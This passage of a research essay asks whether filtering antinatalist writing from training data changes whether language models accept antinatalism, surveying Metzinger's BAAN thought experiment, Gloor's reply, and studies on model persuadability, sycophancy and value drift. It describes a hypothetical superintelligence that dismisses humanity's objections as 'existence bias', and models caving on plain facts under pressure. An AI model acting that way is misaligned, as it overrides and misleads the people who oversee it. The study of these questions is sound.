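Rebuttals can also backfire. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false makes the model believe the claim. A typical reply to Benatar restates his argument over several pages before saying what is wrong with it. A model trained on hundreds of such replies might become more familiar with the argument without becoming more sceptical of it. O'Brien and colleagues also got disappointing results when they added false biology papers to their filtered text. Pretraining may be less prone to the problem than fine-tuning, since it includes an enormous amount of fiction, which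 models don't usually mistake for fact. Moral arguments may also behave differently from factual claims. But the finding is a good reason to write new rebuttals mainly as positive accounts of why people's lives and their future matter, and to restate the antinatalist argument as briefly as possible.

Adding text is fairly cheap. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate roughly a billion tokens of documents. However, their models with added good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average across tests of general ability. A developer who adds rebuttals doesn't need a classifier that can distinguish Benatar's writing from his critics', and keeps books such as Ecclesiastes that a filter could remove.

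The drawback of rebuttals is that they keep the model familiar with antinatalism, so it may bring the subject up more often. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary model raises the argument in half of the conversations where it is relevant and accepts it in 4% of those, or 2% of all relevant conversations. If rebuttals made the model raise the argument in 80% of relevant conversations but accept it in only 1% of those, the overall rate would fall to 0.8%. A filter that made the model raise it in 20% of relevant conversations, and still accept it in 4% of those, would give the same rate. If the filter also made the model easier to persuade, rebuttals would work better.

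Researchers could test this by training four versions of a strong model: one on ordinary text, one with the arguments and their rebuttals removed, one with only the arguments removed, and one on ordinary text plus extra rebuttals. Each would then read the same antinatalist essay before advising a user unsure about having a child. Realistic conversations would suit this test better than two-option questions, which, based on OpenAI's results, would probably exaggerate the differences.

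## Whether a model that derives the argument would accept it

A language model, like a person, can state an argument without believing it. The superintelligence in Metzinger's thought experiment accepts antinatalism because it believes that suffering outweighs joy for almost every creature, that relieving suffering takes priority, and that nobody suffers from not existing. It also believes that humans can't see that this conclusion follows because evolution gave them an "existence bias", a drive to go on living whether or not it is good for them.

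A machine that believes humans have an existence bias can attribute their objections to that bias without checking whether it has made a mistake. Metzinger predicts that humanity would immediately declare war on such a machine, which could take this as further evidence of the bias.

Metzinger leaves open how much priority suffering should get. If its priority is absolute, any pain outweighs any amount of joy. If it is relative, a life with 10 units of joy and 3 of pain is bad on balance only when pain counts more than about 3.3 times as much as joy. In that case, the conclusion depends heavily on how much creatures suffer, and Metzinger admits he may be wrong about that.

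Filtering would not affect any of the machine's beliefs. It learns about suffering and existence bias by studying brains and behaviour, and it gets the priority of suffering from ordinary moral intuitions. It can work out by logic that nobody suffers from not existing. The machine also keeps the values people gave it, and it accepts antinatalism because it is altruistic, as developers would want it to be.

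Metzinger says that a fully rational superintelligence would have no trouble ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to. A language model might differ, because it learns from text written by people who have the existence bias and may pick up some of it.

### Gloor's reply

Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, shares some of Metzinger's outlook. He sees many reasons to prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness and finds merit in the idea of existence bias, though he thinks that counting only good and bad experiences leaves out people's life goals. His main objection is that the scenario is underdetermined, because there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics. The machine's creators would first have to decide exactly what they mean by "ethics" or "altruism", and people don't all mean the same thing. Gloor borrows a comparison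 from Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, that expecting AI to solve ethics is like expecting mathematics to solve it, since flawed inputs produce flawed outputs.

The creators could instead let the machine learn from examples, but they would still have to choose and label the examples and decide how the machine should interpret them. A machine that assumed people value whatever they choose could never discover an existence bias, because it would count people's decisions to stay alive and have children as what they value. A machine that worked out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent could discover a bias, but there are many ways to make a person's values consistent.

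For example, a commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about a survey, points out that people give suffering more weight than happiness but also think it is good to create neutral lives, which are neither happy nor unhappy. Metzinger's machine would keep the first judgement and dismiss the second as existence bias. Another machine could conclude that people value human life for its own sake, and could give suffering somewhat less weight. Both machines would make people's values more consistent, and the survey answers don't favour either approach.

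Gloor also suggests that if the machine could persuade people of its conclusion by argument alone, without trickery, they might accept that it understood their values better than they did. In Metzinger's scenario it can't persuade them, so its creators must have given it instructions that let it stand by a conclusion nearly everyone rejects. Gloor thinks people could reasonably treat such a conclusion as a sign that the instructions were wrong. They could also rule it out in advance by making humanity's survival an axiom, but then the machine could never tell them that the axiom was mistaken.

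Gloor would prefer an AI that helps people understand their own goals and then finds a compromise with the widest possible support, comparatively little suffering and safeguards against catastrophe. He thinks the need for wide support most probably rules out universal antinatalism. It doesn't rule out Metzinger's alternative, in which the machine helps people change their brains so that they suffer less.

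None of this shows that a model would reject antinatalism. But if Gloor is right, whether it accepts the argument depends largely on what its developers told it to take into account, and removing Benatar's work from its training data matters much less.

### Whether reasoning leads every mind to one ethics

Gloor assumes that a reasoner starts with its values, but some philosophers think that reasoning can supply them. If every sufficiently capable mind reached the same ethics, and that ethics included antinatalism, deriving the argument would lead a model to accept it.

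Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make perhaps the best case for convergence in *The Point of View of the Universe*. Like Henry Sidgwick, they hold that people can grasp some moral truths directly through reason, much as they grasp mathematical truths. One of these is that any person's good matters as much as anyone else's. Evolution easily explains why people favour their children and allies, but it has trouble explaining why anyone would think strangers matter equally. De Lazari-Radek and Singer infer that this belief comes from reason. A machine with no relatives to favour should be able to reach the same belief at least as easily as people do.

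But their ethics isn't antinatalist. As Gloor notes, they suggest that happiness and suffering may be strongly symmetrical, in which case a couple with a small risk of having a miserable child would usually have good reason to have a child anyway. So someone who believes in convergence can conclude that a capable AI would accept antinatalism only if they also believe antinatalism is correct. If it is a mistake, better reasoning should lead the AI away from it, whether or not its training data was filtered.

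David Hume is the classic defender of the opposite view, that reason can tell people what follows from their aims and how to achieve them but can't give them aims. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Nick Bostrom argued similarly about AI that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. On this view, an AI could explain antinatalism accurately without sharing it, as a historian can explain the Cathars' objection to having children.

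Philosophers have read the same arguments and still disagree, which is some evidence against convergence. *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers's report on a 2020 survey of the profession, says it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Even antinatalists disagree about which arguments work. In another essay, the antinatalists Häyry and Sukenick conclude that none of the standard arguments against having children is convincing. They reject the arguments from quality of life, risk, consent and the asymmetry of good and bad, and propose to argue from the interests of people who already exist. Someone who believes in convergence can reply that humans are too biased to be a fair test.

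Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 survey to a variety of models. The models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers, even though companies market models such as Claude and Grok as very different. This agreement is weak evidence that reason leads everyone to one ethics, because the models learned from much of the same text and went through similar post-training. Freeborn mentions training data as a possible explanation and warns against calling the answers beliefs. Shi and Haupt also warn that models asked to simulate philosophers may produce a false consensus where real philosophers disagree.

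Research on the inside of models also suggests that they get their values from training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models for internal patterns that correspond to five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The patterns were already present after pretraining, and post-training changed some of them. Strengthening or weakening a pattern shifted the model's moral answers in a predictable way. A model can therefore judge a case differently, even with the same knowledge, after someone adjusts how much it responds to harm. All 14 models were trained on human writing, so the study doesn't show what a mind without that background would conclude.

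For present models, the view that values are an input is better supported. But a model could still accept antinatalism by applying one of the values it was given more strictly than people do, and developers deliberately train models to care about suffering. Metzinger's scenario is similar. It doesn't need convergence, because he denies that there are moral facts to discover, and his machine only tries to make human values consistent.

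### What current models say about human existence

There appears to be no systematic study of how models respond to questions about antinatalism or population ethics. The AI company Opper published an exchange in which several models considered whether universal antinatalism was the "amoral yet only viable" solution to climate change. GPT-5.4 rejected the idea, objecting that the argument treats present human systems as fixed human nature, and that calling it amoral is incoherent because it puts other species and the environment first. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer after reading the other models' answers, but most of those agreed with it. The exchange is anecdotal, and it didn't test whether a good case for antinatalism would have changed the answer.

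Models' views on related questions are slightly better documented. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) put two moral questions, about giving money and choosing a career, to ten configurations of seven models. The answers resembled those of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. This doesn't tell us much about the models' views on extinction, since effective altruists include both people who want humanity to last for millions of years and people who put reducing suffering first.

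In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Kauk suspects that the answers echo the training data, including published polls of experts. The question was only about likelihood, so a model could answer 10% whether it regarded extinction as a catastrophe or a relief.

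*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, tests something closer to Metzinger's premises. It uses 30 scenarios, many of them science fiction, written with the help of language models. Models had to choose between human welfare, less suffering, and whatever norms advanced civilisations elsewhere in the universe might share. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 leaned strongly towards reducing suffering, while Claude models leaned towards human welfare. GPT-5.4 may therefore accept something like the premise that relieving suffering comes first, although it rejected antinatalism in the Opper exchange.

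The author then put a long statement of principles in the prompt, which included an absolute priority on preventing severe suffering. In one scenario, the option that favoured cooperation between civilisations meant letting trillions of simulated beings suffer. Without the statement, models tended to choose that option. With it, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro switched to preventing the suffering. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering also switched, but the version that doesn't reason first did not. This was one scenario with very few runs, but the result is consistent with models applying whatever priorities they are given, and with reasoning making them apply those priorities more strictly.

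Killing people goes a step further than accepting antinatalism, and models seem to have absorbed some of the ordinary resistance to it. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that seven of eight models would pull a lever to divert a runaway tram towards fewer people. When stopping the tram required pushing a man off a footbridge, the models' answers also reflected the importance people attach to personal force and intention. However, these cases are among the most discussed in philosophy, so the models may have been repeating familiar answers.

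### How easily arguments move models

A model may change its first answer over a long conversation. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models answered political and moral questions very consistently when asked repeatedly, but that their answers changed significantly when the prompt included arguments for or against a claim. On some questions about punishment and civil obedience, they switched sides. Their answers about child abuse hardly changed, and the paper attributes this to safety training. Developers probably give models much less safety training about the ethics of having children.

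Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured the effect of debate and of reading. In the debates, two models took opposite sides on a moral dilemma or on whether to answer a risky request, and argued for up to ten rounds. In the reading test, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and then answered 51 political questions. The researchers recorded both what the models said and what they did when a task required a choice that implied a position, such as picking a vegan restaurant. These are the percentages of answers and choices that changed:

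| Model | Debate: stated view | Debate: action | Reading: stated view | Reading: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

In the reading test, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated views. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% in the research test, where it chose its own sources. A model that looks up antinatalism while answering a question may therefore be less affected than one whose user gives it Benatar's whole book, though the tests used political questions, not questions about antinatalism.

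A changed answer doesn't always mean that the model found the argument good. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5, GPT-5 changed its stated view 72.7% of the time if the persuader relied on information and 64.4% of the time if it cited prominent people. A model that was weighing evidence should show a larger difference.

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes conversations in which models abandoned plain facts although the user offered no evidence against them. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after a user said they were friends and that friends trust each other. Others stopped defending 2 + 2 = 4 after the user applied the models' earlier admissions about uncertainty to arithmetic. The researchers found conversations that worked in each of the five subjects they tested, although some models from February 2026 held out longer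 than those from October 2025. If a user can talk a model out of arithmetic, the user doesn't need a sound argument to talk it into antinatalism, and another user may be able to talk it out of antinatalism just as easily.

On moral questions, users can also attack the idea of having values at all. Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, wrote 90 challenges based on philosophical traditions, including moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each model had moved from its original position. The most stable model gave way at least partly on 23% of the challenges and the least stable on 87%, but no model gave way completely on more than about 12%. Most of the shifts were partial concessions, which a thoughtful person might also make in response to a good philosophical point. Human judges often disagreed about whether a model had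 held its position or partly given way, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The way a user tells the story may matter as much as the argument. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' verdicts on everyday conflicts mostly stayed the same when the wording changed slightly, but were highly sensitive to whose point of view the story took. A model might therefore answer questions about procreation differently for a hopeful parent and for an adult who wishes never to have been born, even if both describe the same family.

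Long conversations don't always change a model's values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play people with particular values through repeated conversations. By a strict measure, the values drifted for only 1.9% of the characters that GPT-4o played. But *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that three models moved away from their usual assistant character during philosophical discussions about AI and when users treated them as a therapist. If the values from post-training belong mainly to that character, moving away from it could weaken them. The study didn't test discussions about whether humanity should exist.

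Models can also reason their way back to their original views. In the LessWrong experiments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 discussed whether an AI should defer to the norms of advanced civilisations. One copy had instructions to be more sympathetic to the idea, but by about the 24th turn it had essentially adopted the critic's position and returned to the importance of human oversight. A model that derived antinatalism might likewise return to its trained values, though this was one conversation about another subject.

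To test whether an argument itself is convincing, researchers have to remove social pressure. *Who Flips?* (2026) does this by showing a model arguments against correct answers, written by the same model or a different one, without saying that anyone disagrees. It uses general-knowledge questions, but the method would suit antinatalism well, because a model that derives the argument is in the same position as one reading an argument it wrote itself.

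### Training a model to argue well

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested a version of the idea that practice in moral argument makes a model harder to mislead. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that, as formally stated, no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, then argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, including Kant's ethics and utilitarianism. It wrote eight answers each time and compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the answers it judged better argued.

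The judging itself was reasonable. When the model consistently preferred one of two human-written arguments, whichever came first, it agreed with human raters about 79% of the time. The researchers then tested the trained model on new moral questions:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
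| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgement didn't improve. It also became more likely to accept a user's framing of a question. The same increase appeared when a larger model rescored the answers, although the two scoring models often gave individual answers different scores.

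De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is usually the one in the prompt. Suppose a user writes, "Since any child would be harmed by being born, should I tell my sister not to have one?" Such a model might give firm advice based on this antinatalist premise without having derived or examined it.

In this experiment at least, practice in moral argument made the model a more forceful advocate for whichever ethical theory it was assigned, without committing it to any one of them. It learned to argue from all five standpoints in the same confident style, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning would lead the model to a single ethics, but the researchers rewarded it for arguing well from an assigned standpoint, not for trying to find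 the correct one. They also trained only one small model, once for each version of the method.

### What these tests miss

Nearly all of these studies record what a model says in a chat, and its actions may differ. Au and Noronha cite earlier work that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and the actions they choose. In Geng and colleagues' debates, GPT-5 changed its stated views more often than its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet did the opposite. Stated views shifted early in a conversation, whereas actions kept changing as it got longer. A short chat about antinatalism could therefore miss an effect that would appear after hours of work as an agent. Even the actions in that study were small choices in artificial tasks, very different from advising thousands of couples or running a hospital.

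A chat test can also miss a change in a model's dispositions if the model reasons before it answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on partly or wholly harmful data. When 75% of the data was harmful, the model's rate of good answers to questions about self-interest fell by 21 percentage points if it answered immediately, but by only 5 points if it first reasoned for 256 tokens. The drop was smaller partly because reasoning improved every model's answers, which left less room for differences. An antinatalist leaning could likewise stay hidden when a model reasons first and appear when it answers immediately.

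Current models were also trained on both Benatar's case for antinatalism and his critics' replies. A model that rejects the argument may be repeating the critics, and one that accepts it may be repeating Benatar. A filtered model that derived the argument would have seen neither, so it could be more or less likely than a current model to accept it. Researchers who test such a model should also give it an equally polished argument that people have a duty to have as many happy children as possible. If it accepted both, that would show only that it is easy to persuade. If it accepted only the antinatalist argument, even when the other came second, that would be better evidence that the argument itself had an effect.
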